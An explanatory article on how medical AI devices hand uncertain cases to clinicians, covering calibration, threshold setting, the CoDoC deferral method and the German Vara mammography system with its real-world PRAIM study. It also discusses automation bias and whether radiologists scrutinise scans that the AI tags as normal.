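# Handing over to a clinician when a medical AI device is unsure, and how human review fails

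## Why manufacturers ask a clinician to take over when the AI is unsure

An AI medical device is software, sold alone or built into a machine, that uses artificial intelligence to detect, measure, diagnose or treat disease. Most current devices use machine learning, which means developers fit a model to a large set of past cases instead of writing its rules by hand. Many of these devices act or advise when their output is likely to be right, and pass the rest of the cases to a doctor, nurse or other clinician.

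Suppose a hospital uses an AI device to rule out prostate cancer. A man has an MRI scan, and the device estimates a 98% probability that the scan contains no significant cancer. That is above the manufacturer's threshold of 95%, so a report of "no significant cancer" goes to his urologist, no radiologist reads the images, and he goes home without a biopsy. The next man's scan has a faint dark patch near the edge of the gland, and the estimate is 70%. The device issues no result, and the scan goes to a radiologist, who reads it from scratch and decides whether the man needs a biopsy. These numbers are illustrative, but *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* is a case study of a prostate MRI platform that works in a similar way, with a cautious rule-out pathway that sends uncertain scans to manual review. Users of that platform can also overrule it and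 send a scan to a radiologist themselves, for instance when the image quality is poor.

The 98% and the 70% are the device's *confidence*, its own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. "Unsure" means only that this number fell below the threshold. Confidence is a good guide when it has good *calibration*, meaning that it matches actual accuracy. For example, 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence are right. The transfer of the second scan to the radiologist is a *handover*. *Selective prediction* (engineers also call it abstention or deferral) is a design in which the AI withholds its output on cases where it is likely to be wrong. All of this falls under *human in the loop*, a broader term for any arrangement in which a person must decide, approve or be ready to intervene before or while a device acts.

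The first man could still have cancer. Even a perfectly calibrated device is wrong on two in every hundred scans that it scores at 98%. Such a mistake is called a *confident error*, and it triggers no handover because the confidence is high. In his case it would be a *false negative*, which means missing a condition that is present or leaving it untreated. The opposite mistake, a *false positive*, is reporting or treating a condition that is absent.

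Clinicians also make mistakes when they work with machines. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it conflicts with other evidence or one's own correct judgment. *Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of a system that has usually been right. *Use error* is regulators' term for a user's action, or failure to act, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend.

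### How much control the clinician keeps

*Artificial Intelligence* (Koen Cobbaert, 2021), a chapter of a handbook on the regulation of medical software, sorts devices by how much a person can intervene. Under *direct control*, the AI performs a task and then waits for the user to act before it continues. For example, a skin-cancer tool can label a photographed lesion benign or malignant, and the doctor then checks both the lesion and the label before making a diagnosis. Under *supervisory control*, the device senses, decides and acts on its own while a person supervises and can step in. An example is an automated insulin pump that adjusts its dose every few minutes and that the wearer or a nurse can stop. Under *no control*, the device acts on its own and nobody could intervene in time. Cobbaert's example is a robot for eye surgery, which might work too fast and too finely for a surgeon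 to correct it mid-movement. People would supervise it by periodically reviewing its results for individual patients or groups of patients.

Cobbaert also allows for hybrids, which leave the user in control of some functions but not others. A device with handover is an unusual hybrid because control is divided by patient rather than by function. The radiologist had full control over the reading of the scan that scored 70%, but nobody had any control over the reading of the one that scored 98%. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data-protection law, uses the term "partially automated" for systems like this, which make the medical decision but request human input in certain cases.

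According to Cobbaert, a person in the loop can help only if they are aware of the situation and have the time and means to intervene. *Beyond Automation* adds that they need knowledge, authority and enough independence to challenge the output. A radiologist reviewing a handed-over scan during an ordinary working day has most of these, while a sleeping insulin pump wearer has little more than the pump's stop button.

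Devices also differ in how far they reach into the clinical decision. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, divide a decision into four stages, and a device can automate any of them:

- **Acquiring information.** SubtleMR removes noise from MRI images and leaves their interpretation to the reader.
- **Analysing it.** Icobrain measures the volume of brain structures, which gives the doctor new information but no diagnosis.
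- **Selecting a decision.** Briefcase flags scans with suspected bleeding in the brain so that a radiologist reads them sooner.
- **Carrying the decision out.** FluoroShield moves the shutters that narrow an X-ray beam during live imaging, which spares the patient and the staff some radiation.

The prostate device works at the third stage. When it hands a case over, it has already analysed the images but has not made the decision. Handover is hardly an issue for a device that only cleans up images, since the clinician was going to interpret every image anyway.

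### The manufacturers' reasons

Cobbaert writes that some manufacturers design their devices so that a person has to take over whenever the AI's confidence drops. They have several reasons for this, not all related to the patient.

The most formal reason comes from risk management. Device makers generally follow ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and it requires the manufacturer to reduce every risk to an acceptable level. In June 2026 ISO (2026) published a companion guide for machine-learning devices, which does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. An August 2025 draft of the guide, ISO's *Medical devices*, lists risk controls in order of priority. Safe design comes first, which for machine learning includes sound training data. Protective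 measures come second, including alarms and human oversight with a mechanism for intervening. Information and training for users come last, including a strategy for handing control from the device to the user and instructions for keeping up the user's skills.

A clinician's check is a legitimate risk control, but the plan for the handover is among the last controls a manufacturer should turn to. This is because better training data reduces the number of wrong outputs whoever is on duty, while a handover plan works only if a particular person reads it, remembers it and has time to act on it.

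A manufacturer that relies on the clinician must show that the clinician can take over effectively, because ISO 14971 requires proof that each risk control is effective. The 2025 draft suggests usability tests to show that a user can intervene. It counts use error as foreseeable misuse and lists over-trust among the risks to evaluate. It also warns that a high level of autonomy can reduce the user's awareness of the situation and ability to step in. European device law separately requires manufacturers to eliminate or reduce the risk of use error.

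The regulatory system does not require a device to be free of errors. COCIR, the trade body for European makers of imaging equipment and health software, explains in *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021) that a false negative does not count as a "fault condition" as long as the device stays within its expected accuracy. A device that drifts out of specification does have a fault. Confident errors at the expected rate are therefore part of normal operation. The manufacturer must weigh them against the device's benefits but need not prevent each one.

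The reason engineers tend to find most attractive is statistical. A device that hands over its doubtful cases is more accurate on the cases it keeps. Suppose a device reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, and 60 of those errors are among its 200 least confident readings. If it hands those 200 to a clinician, it gets 760 of the remaining 800 right, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 95% without any change to the model.

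Whether patients benefit depends on how accurately the clinician reads the other 200 scans. If the clinician reads them with 90% accuracy, they make 20 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 60. If the clinician also finds these scans hard and reads them with only 70% accuracy, they make 60 errors, and the total stays at 100. The device's accuracy on the scans it kept is 95% in both cases, so a manufacturer that reports only that figure hasn't shown whether the handover helped.

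Handover also lets clinicians spend their limited time on the cases where the software is unsure. *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* makes this argument for sleep medicine, where wearable sensors are likely to produce more recordings than people can review. The software scores the night's sleep, and a clinician reviews the stretches it is unsure about. A hospital deciding whether to buy a device may care as much about the hours saved as about its accuracy.

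Rare diseases are another reason to involve a clinician, because a model may have few examples to learn from. Cobbaert accepts that in such cases the AI may need a human in the loop to perform at its best. When a scan resembles nothing in the training data, a specialist can still draw on textbook knowledge, the patient's history and memories of unusual cases. But the device hands over only if its confidence drops on such a scan, and having too few training examples can make the confidence estimate unreliable as well as the diagnosis.

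The remaining reasons are commercial and legal. A device that "aids" a clinician usually has an easier route to market than one that replaces the clinician's reading. In the United States, most machine-learning devices have come through premarket notification, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Many earlier computer aids for radiologists can serve as precedents, but there are fewer for devices that read scans alone. Without a precedent, the manufacturer must ask the FDA to recognise a new type of device or seek premarket approval, the strictest route, which involves clinical trials. In the European Union, as COCIR explains, the risk class of software depends on how critical the patient's condition is and how important the software's information is to the decision. A higher class brings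 more scrutiny, so manufacturers have an incentive to claim less for their software's output. The benefit is limited, since the vast majority of medical software still falls into a class that needs an outside assessment.

This incentive shapes the wording on the label. EnsoSleep is software that marks sleep stages and pauses in breathing on overnight recordings. Its FDA-approved indications state: "All automatically scored events are subject to verification by a qualified clinician." A manufacturer can add a sentence like that with little effort or expense, and it doesn't show how carefully anyone verifies the events.

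Handing over to a clinician may help the manufacturer a good deal after an injury, though. Macquarie University's *How machine learning supports clinician decision making*, which describes an Australian research project, states the usual position that clinicians remain accountable for diagnoses and treatments whatever the AI contributed. *Clinical AI in Radiology* presents this as a merit of the human in the loop, because responsibility for the final reading stays with the radiologist. Radiologists can see it differently, because a manufacturer that passes on its doubtful cases also passes on much of the responsibility for the cases most likely to go wrong. How much is not always clear, and Cobbaert notes that after an error people still have to work out whether the fault lay with the doctor, the AI, the input data or an attacker.

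Risk control, accuracy and limited data are therefore safety reasons for handing over to a clinician, although better accuracy figures and shorter worklists also help sell devices. Market access and liability are different, because they would give manufacturers a reason to keep a human in the loop even if that person caught no errors.

### Cobbaert's objection

The safety reasons depend on the clinician being a reliable part of the system, which Cobbaert disputes. People who form a good first impression of a device tend to stop noticing its mistakes, or they forget and forgive them. Cobbaert calls this overtrust, and compares the clinician to the driver of a partly self-driving car who, after a long stretch without trouble, no longer watches closely enough to take over in time.

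AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, has a similar worry, based on how clinical work is changing. Clinicians who once made the diagnosis now review the AI's diagnosis, as the "final filter" before the patient. AHRQ doubts that people review consistently. Complacency is a particular danger with highly reliable systems, because attention fades between the rare errors. Automation bias grows under time pressure and heavy workload, the same conditions that lead hospitals to buy these devices. AHRQ and Cobbaert both also warn of deskilling over time. A radiologist who always reads scans with AI may slowly lose the ability to read them without it.

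If that is right, improving a device can weaken the check on it. Cobbaert concludes that it is sometimes safer to take the human out of the loop, as the FDA once required for a laboratory test, and that the right balance differs from case to case. The chapter also mentions a milder remedy from one radiology study, in which radiologist and software together might be more accurate when the software offered more than one possible answer, because the radiologist then had to choose.

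The objection is worth taking seriously, but it rests on an analogy and on general research on automation. Cobbaert gives no measurements of clinicians working with a device that hands over its doubtful cases. COCIR, a trade body for manufacturers, printed nearly the same passage in its own analysis, and it has some interest in rules that allow devices without a human check.

The risk of overtrust also varies between handovers. The radiologist who receives the 70% scan knows it needs reading because the device gave no result, and so does not have to notice that something is wrong. The risk is greater when clinicians must also check the device's confident outputs, nearly all of which are right, and when a device that has run for hours returns control at short notice.

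A handover therefore protects patients only so far as three assumptions hold:

1. **The device knows when it is unsure.** Its confidence has to fall on the cases it would get wrong. In the example of 1,000 scans, 60 of the 100 errors lay among the 200 least confident readings. Had the errors been spread evenly, only 20 would have been there, and the handover would have cost the same reading time for a third of the catch.
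2. **The clinician handles the handed-over case well.** That means at least as well as the same clinician would have done with no AI involved, although these cases are harder than average and the clinician may now see few easy ones.
3. **The clinician catches errors in the rest.** Forty wrong readings remained among the 800 scans that the device kept. If nobody looks at those scans, nobody will find the errors at that stage. If somebody does look, 19 out of every 20 readings will turn out to be right, and the reviewer has to stay alert for the twentieth.

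## How a device decides that it is unsure

Whether a device knows when it is unsure depends on how its software calculates confidence and where the manufacturer sets the threshold.

### From raw score to confidence

A typical image classifier ends with one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. Logits can be any number, so a function called softmax converts them into percentages that add up to 100. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. Say the prostate device gives a scan 3.5 for "no significant cancer" and 1.2 for "cancer". The powers are 33.1 and 3.3, so "no significant cancer" gets 33.1 out of 36.4, or 91%. Developers conventionally treat this percentage as the model's confidence, as *MedFormer-UR* (2026) describes.

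When a network assigns 91% confidence to each of a set of answers, the calculation doesn't guarantee that 91% of them are right. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* that medical training data are often limited and unbalanced, so a network fits its training cases too closely and its percentages become unreliable.

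Developers commonly get a confidence score from a language model in one of two ways. They can ask the model to rate its own answer from 0 to 100, or they can read off the probability it gave to the words of the answer as it produced them. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, found the probabilities more accurate overall than the self-ratings for every model they tried, though the difference was small for the best model, GPT-4o.

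### Checking calibration

To check calibration, a tester takes cases with known answers that the developers did not train on, and sorts the outputs into bins by confidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, a device might produce 1,000 outputs. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and 90% are right. For the other 400, its average confidence is 70% and 60% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or seven percentage points.

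An average like this can hide differences between specialties. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six language models released in 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. The ECE ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Averaged over the models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. One threshold for all specialties would therefore let through more errors in some than in others.

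*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found something similar in intensive-care data. The main model predicted 25 conditions with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 2%. Withholding its least certain predictions should have improved the rest, but its average score for telling patients with a condition from those without fell from 0.739 to 0.705 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers attribute the drop to overconfidence on the rarer conditions. Their measure of overconfidence is questionable because it includes only patients who turned out to have the condition, and even a perfectly calibrated model shows a large error on that group. The drop in the score doesn't depend on this measure, though some of it arises at strict thresholds that leave very unbalanced groups of patients.

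Good calibration is also not enough for a useful handover. A model that gives every case 90% and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, yet no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. Handover also needs good ranking, meaning that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studied software that outlines structures in medical images, removed roughly 80% of the error by handing over the least certain 25%. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration that divides all logits by a constant, did not improve on this. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Answer or Defer?* that if recalibration keeps the cases in the same order, a threshold can still only select the same groups of cases. Calibration matters when somebody has to read the confidence as an error rate, for instance to compare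 it with a clinician's.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers use two figures to describe how a threshold splits the cases:

- **Coverage** is the number of cases kept divided by all cases.
- **Selective risk** is the number of errors among the kept cases divided by the number kept.

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the handover reduced coverage from 100% to 80% and risk from 10% to 5%. A stricter threshold would reduce coverage further, and would also reduce risk if the ranking was good. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, plots risk against coverage for every threshold. The area under that curve measures the quality of the ranking without requiring a choice of threshold.

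A manufacturer might decide on a tolerable error rate and pick the threshold that lets the device handle the most cases itself without exceeding that rate. But a threshold can look good on the test cases by luck. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested ways of setting the threshold on five vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using three sets of medical questions and a tolerance of 20% errors. A fixed confidence cut-off of 0.8 exceeded the tolerance in 12 of 28 combinations of model, question set and confidence method. Choosing the threshold on labelled local cases, without a safety margin, exceeded it in 14 of 36. Adding a statistical margin to allow for luck reduced this to 1 of 20, but often no threshold passed, and none did at a tolerance of 5%.

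### Comparing the AI with the clinician

A tolerable error rate for the AI takes no account of who receives the other cases. If the aim is to make as few errors as possible, the device should hand over a case whenever the AI's expected error exceeds the clinician's:

hand over if 1 − *c* > *h*

*c* is the device's calibrated confidence and *h* is the probability that the clinician gets this case wrong. If *h* is 15%, the threshold is 85%, so the device keeps a case at 90% confidence and hands it over at 80%. A threshold of 95%, like the prostate device's, makes sense under this rule if the radiologist would misread about 5% of the scans on which the device's confidence is near 95%. A hospital can add the cost of the clinician's time to *h* and count a missed cancer as worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

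The hard part is estimating *h*. Cases that are difficult for the software are often difficult for people too, so a clinician's average error rate is the wrong figure to use.

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in 2023, learns from past cases whether to rely on the AI or the clinician. It needs three things for each case: the AI's score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's reading, and the true answer, for example from a biopsy (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It needs no images and does not change the diagnostic AI. CoDoC estimates how much more accurate the clinician is than the AI at each score, which its developers call the advantage function. It hands over cases at scores where it estimates that the clinician is more accurate. Typically, the clinician gets cases with scores in the middle,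 and the AI decides those with very low or very high scores.

A simpler method is to try many pairs of thresholds and keep the best, much as the German breast-screening system in the next section does. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, the preprint of the CoDoC paper, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) point out that when the records contain few cancers, many pairs fit them equally well, and some of those pairs will do badly on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The two methods performed almost identically on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small American one.

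The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Two readers normally assess each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC handed its doubtful cases to this process, the combination detected cancer as well as the readers alone, and the number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The headline result was 25% fewer false positives, but the preprint's table shows a drop closer to a fifth, with the share of healthy women correctly cleared rising from 96.1% to 96.9%.

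In the second test, Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial AI systems, using chest X-rays from 23,954 people at tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three systems but gave no gain for the other two. For those two, the researchers then let the rule use up to ten separate handover bands and even gave it the unfair advantage of training on the test cases, but still found almost no gain. Both systems were so much better than the radiologists that confidence scores could not pick out a useful group of cases for the radiologists to take over.

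Both tests replayed old records, and no clinic used CoDoC on patients. Both tests also relied on the assumption that the clinician and the AI read each case independently.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

A confidence of 50% can have two different causes. One is that the case itself is ambiguous, for example when the image is noisy, the edge of a tumour is blurred, or experts would disagree about it. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. The other is that the training data contained too few similar cases, perhaps because the disease is rare or the hospital uses a different scanner. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, and more data of the right kind can reduce it.

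The distinction affects what a clinician should see after a handover. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe medicines. For ambiguous cases, the clinicians preferred a summary of the competing options. When the AI lacked relevant data, they leaned towards having it make no recommendation. That seems right, since a recommendation made without that data would have little basis and could still sway the clinician.

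A single softmax percentage can't separate aleatoric from epistemic doubt, but comparing several networks trained on the same data can. Suppose four networks each give a scan a 50% chance of cancer. Their predictions all indicate that the evidence is balanced, so the doubt is aleatoric. If two networks give 2% and two give 98%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction is nearly certain and the two pairs contradict each other, so most of the doubt is epistemic. Engineers measure this with entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 split and 0 for certainty. The entropy of the average prediction is 1 bit in both examples. The average entropy of the individual predictions is 1 bit in the first example and 0.14 bits in the second, where the remaining 0.86 bits measure the disagreement.

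Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation than training several networks. It runs one network many times on the same image and switches off a random part of it each time. Hauke and colleagues did this 30 times per image with a chest X-ray classifier trained on 137,593 images. Some outputs looked confident but varied a lot between runs, and large errors were more common among them. But adding this variation as a signal improved detection of the classifier's errors only from 0.74 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

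The same method did worse on photographs of the retina. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared seven ways of handing over cases of suspected glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy on the images the device kept fell as it handed over more. Plain softmax confidence worked as intended on familiar images.

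### Why unfamiliar cases can still get high confidence

Softmax always divides 100% among the answers that the developers listed, and "unlike anything in the training data" is usually not one of them. A skin-cancer tool whose only possible answers are "benign" and "malignant" will return one of the two even for a photograph of a carpet.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type, can come arbitrarily close to 100% confidence on inputs far from their training data. Far enough from that data, the network's logits change along straight lines, so the gap between them keeps growing, and softmax converts a large gap into near-certainty.

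Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that a different mechanism matters more in practice. Before it calculates the logits, a network reduces the image to a list of features, and this step can lose the details that made the image unusual. If a rare tumour ends up with much the same features as a common harmless cyst, the network classifies it as a cyst, with the same high confidence it would have for a real one.

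Neural networks are not always highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, outputs often drift towards a constant, roughly the best guess one could make without looking at the image. In screening, that guess can itself be confident. If 3% of the training patients had the disease, the best blind guess is a 97% probability of being healthy, so a device that hands over cases below 95% confidence would not send this one to a clinician.

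Teaching a device directly when to hand over may not solve the problem. In the glaucoma study, one of the two learned rules mostly handed over eyes with glaucoma, whether or not the classifier would have misread them. When Wundram and Baumgartner tried photographs from a camera absent from the training data, none of the seven models classified them acceptably, so testing the handover was pointless.

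A stricter threshold is no cure for confident errors, because raising it from 95% to 98% does nothing about an error made at 99%.

### How well current models do

Much of the 2026 research tests general-purpose vision-language models, and the results are mostly poor. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested six of them on brain MRI. Their average confidence in wrong answers was between 82% and 97%, and 33–46% of all their answers were wrong with high confidence. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that three models rated their confidence in their first-choice diagnosis at about 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5, whether dermatologists had found the case easy or hard. It advises against using these ratings to decide when to hand over to a clinician.

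Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested handover with eight models that judged whether brain MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no confidence threshold brought any model's error rate down to 5%. At an error rate of 10%, the best model kept 24.4% of the slices rather than handing them over, and the others kept at most 2.5%. When the best model reported an abnormality, its confidence averaged 97% whether or not it was right.

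In the same study, one model met the 5% target on slices from healthy volunteers without handing over any, because it rarely reported an abnormality. But it found only 42% of the abnormal slices from the glioma patients. A manufacturer that checks its threshold mainly on healthy people could approve a device like this.

Different training may make a model's probabilities more accurate. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a medical model to give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing the answer as text. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01 to 0.09 on four kinds of task, compared with 0.13 to 0.42 for a version that wrote text, and accuracy was similar on most of them. They had to reconstruct the text version's probabilities, which may exaggerate the difference, and they did not test unfamiliar data.

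None of these models is an approved device, and CoDoC did much better with specialised mammography software. A manufacturer can't assume either outcome for its own product, so it has to test the threshold on patients like those who will use the product.

### What a handover is worth: 10,000 cases

In an invented example, an AI receives 10,000 cases, keeps 7,000 and gets 1% of those wrong, which is 70 errors. It hands the other 3,000, which are harder, to clinicians, who get 15% of them wrong. That adds 450 errors, for a total of 520.

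Without the AI, clinicians would make the same 450 errors on the hard cases and get 5% of the 7,000 easier ones wrong, which adds 350 errors for a total of 800. The AI therefore prevents 280 errors, all of them in the cases it keeps.

The handover itself may change how clinicians decide. They might take the lack of an AI result as a sign that nothing is wrong, or they might be out of practice at deciding without the AI.

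| Clinicians' error rate on the 3,000 | Their errors | AI's errors on the 7,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 450 | 70 | 520 |
| 20% | 600 | 70 | 670 |
| 24.3% | about 730 | 70 | about 800 |
| 30% | 900 | 70 | 970 |

Each extra percentage point adds 30 errors, so the benefit disappears once the rate passes about 24.3%. It also disappears if the AI's error rate on the cases it does not hand over rises from 1% to 5%, as it might with a new scanner or a different group of patients.

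Simulations usually leave the 15% fixed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, explain that researchers typically collect the AI's and the clinicians' decisions separately and combine them afterwards. This assumes that clinicians who learn that the AI has abstained will decide exactly as they would without an AI. CoDoC's evaluation made the same assumption, which did not hold when Jabbour and colleagues tested it on 259 clinicians.

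## Breast screening in Germany: a device that speaks only when confident

CoDoC never reached a clinic, but Vara, a German system built on a similar idea, has. The Berlin company that makes it, also called Vara, puts its share of Germany's organised breast screening at more than half (Vara, 2026).

The German programme screens women aged 50 to 69 who have no symptoms. Each exam consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast, and two radiologists read it independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests such as ultrasound or MRI. About six women in every 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so nearly every exam a radiologist reads is normal.

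Vara's software scores each exam from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious) and has two thresholds. Exams below the lower threshold get a "normal" tag, which the radiologist sees in the worklist before opening the images. For exams above the upper threshold, the software has a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the exam without help, and if they judge it unsuspicious, the software shows an alert and marks the suspicious region. The radiologist can accept the alert and change their assessment, or reject it. Between the two thresholds, the software gives no output and the radiologist reads the exam as usual.

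In this form, Vara makes no decisions alone. Unlike with the prostate device, radiologists read the exams on which Vara is confident as well as the doubtful ones, so the results are relevant to whether clinicians catch errors Vara makes when it is confident.

### The design study

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call this arrangement "decision referral". They tested it with many pairs of thresholds on old mammograms from eight German screening sites. In their main example, they set the lower threshold so that 3% of the cancers in a tuning dataset fell below it, and the upper one so that 2% of the normal exams fell above it. They then tested this pair on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites not involved in developing the software.

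| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone, deciding every exam | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when confident, radiologist otherwise | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone did worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the combination, using the same software, did better on both because the AI no longer had to classify the exams it was unsure about. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the AI's score for telling cancers from normal exams was 0.951 over all exams and 0.982 over those on which it was confident. In the combination, the AI correctly tagged 63% of exams as normal.

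With another pair of thresholds, the AI cleared 73.8% of exams, but the AI and radiologist together found slightly fewer cancers than a radiologist alone. A much more cautious pair raised the share of cancers found to 93.3%, but the AI cleared only 44.5% of exams and more healthy women got a false alarm than with a radiologist alone.

All of these results come from a simulation that assumed radiologists accept every confident output, including a "normal" tag on an exam with cancer and every false alert. Leibig and colleagues chose this assumption to avoid guessing how people respond to the software. They point out that a radiologist who corrects an AI error can only improve on the simulated result. But radiologists can also reject a correct alert, as the paper acknowledges, which would make the real result worse than the simulated one.

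For the doubtful exams, the simulation used decisions that radiologists had made years earlier without any AI. This kept the clinicians' error rate fixed, like the 15% in the example of 10,000 cases. The only cancers in the dataset were ones that screening had found, so a cancer that both readers had missed couldn't count as an error. Vara funded the study.

### What happened when radiologists used it

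In the PRAIM study, a team from the University of Lübeck, Vara and several screening centres then followed the system in daily use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women whose exams were read by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

For every exam, each radiologist could use either Vara's viewer or their usual software, which did not display the AI's output. These choices, rather than any assignment, determined which group a woman was in. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through Vara's viewer. This gave 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers had used the AI.

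After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The unadjusted results are less favourable to AI. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and led to 44.5 recalls per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. More than half of the relative gain in detection therefore comes from the adjustment, as does all of the favourable result on recalls, so it matters whether the adjustment was right.

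It was necessary because of what the researchers call "reading behavior bias". Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in Vara's worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read all the tagged exams in Vara's viewer, which has a tab that presents them one after another for quick reading, and then switched to their old software for the rest. One reason for switching was that Vara's viewer at first lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images at once and helps with suspicious findings. Another was that it was easier to show everyone's annotations at a consensus conference if all the readers had used the same software.

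As a result, the software considered 59.4% of exams in the AI group normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. A group with more normal exams has fewer cancers to find, so a raw comparison makes the AI look worse at detection than it was. The larger share of normal exams alone would also have led to fewer recalls in the AI group, but the raw figures show more, so differences between radiologists must have mattered too.

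Eisemann and colleagues had not foreseen this and had to replace their planned analysis. For each exam, they estimated how likely its readers were to use Vara's viewer, given whether the software had classified the exam as normal. They gave the most weight to exams that could easily have been in either group, and little weight to exams whose readers almost always or almost never used the AI. Several other adjustment methods gave similar results. When they ran the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the effect nearly vanished, as it should, although the margin of error was about ten percentage points either way.

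This adjustment is reasonable, but it can't balance the groups as well as random assignment would have. It accounts only for whether an exam was tagged normal. If radiologists also chose a viewer for the untagged exams based on how worrying those exams looked, some bias would remain. In the raw data, 3.7% of the untagged exams in the AI group scored high enough for the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group, though this gap may only reflect differences between sites.

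The control group was also not entirely free of AI. A radiologist who opened an exam in the old software because it had no tag already knew that the AI had not classified it as normal.

### How closely radiologists read the exams tagged normal

Reading times are the most direct evidence of attention. The table shows them alongside each category's share of all 461,818 exams.

| Software's assessment | Share of exams | What the radiologist sees in Vara's viewer | Median reading time |
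|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: normal | 56.7% | "Normal" tag before reading | 16 seconds |
| Not confident | about 42% | No tag and no alert | 30 seconds |
| Confident: suspicious | 1.5% | Alert, if the radiologist judges the exam unsuspicious | 99 seconds |

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged exams, about half as long as on exams without a confident output. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because exams that the software classifies confidently are probably easy for people too, and radiologists might have read them quickly without a tag. The researchers could not check this because they could not measure reading times in the control group. The mean time for tagged exams was 39 seconds, so radiologists must have studied some of them for much longer than the median.

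Much of the system's purpose is also to shift radiologists' attention from exams that the software considers normal to the others, where cancer is far more common. Across both groups, radiologists found 0.17 cancers per 1,000 exams that the software considered normal and 14.2 per 1,000 among all the others, more than 80 times the rate.

It is harder to tell whether radiologists missed cancers because of the tag. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 exams that the software had also classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group's exams tagged normal.

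Less scrutiny could explain this gap. A radiologist who sees "normal" and moves on after 16 seconds may overlook a faint sign that they would have noticed without the tag.

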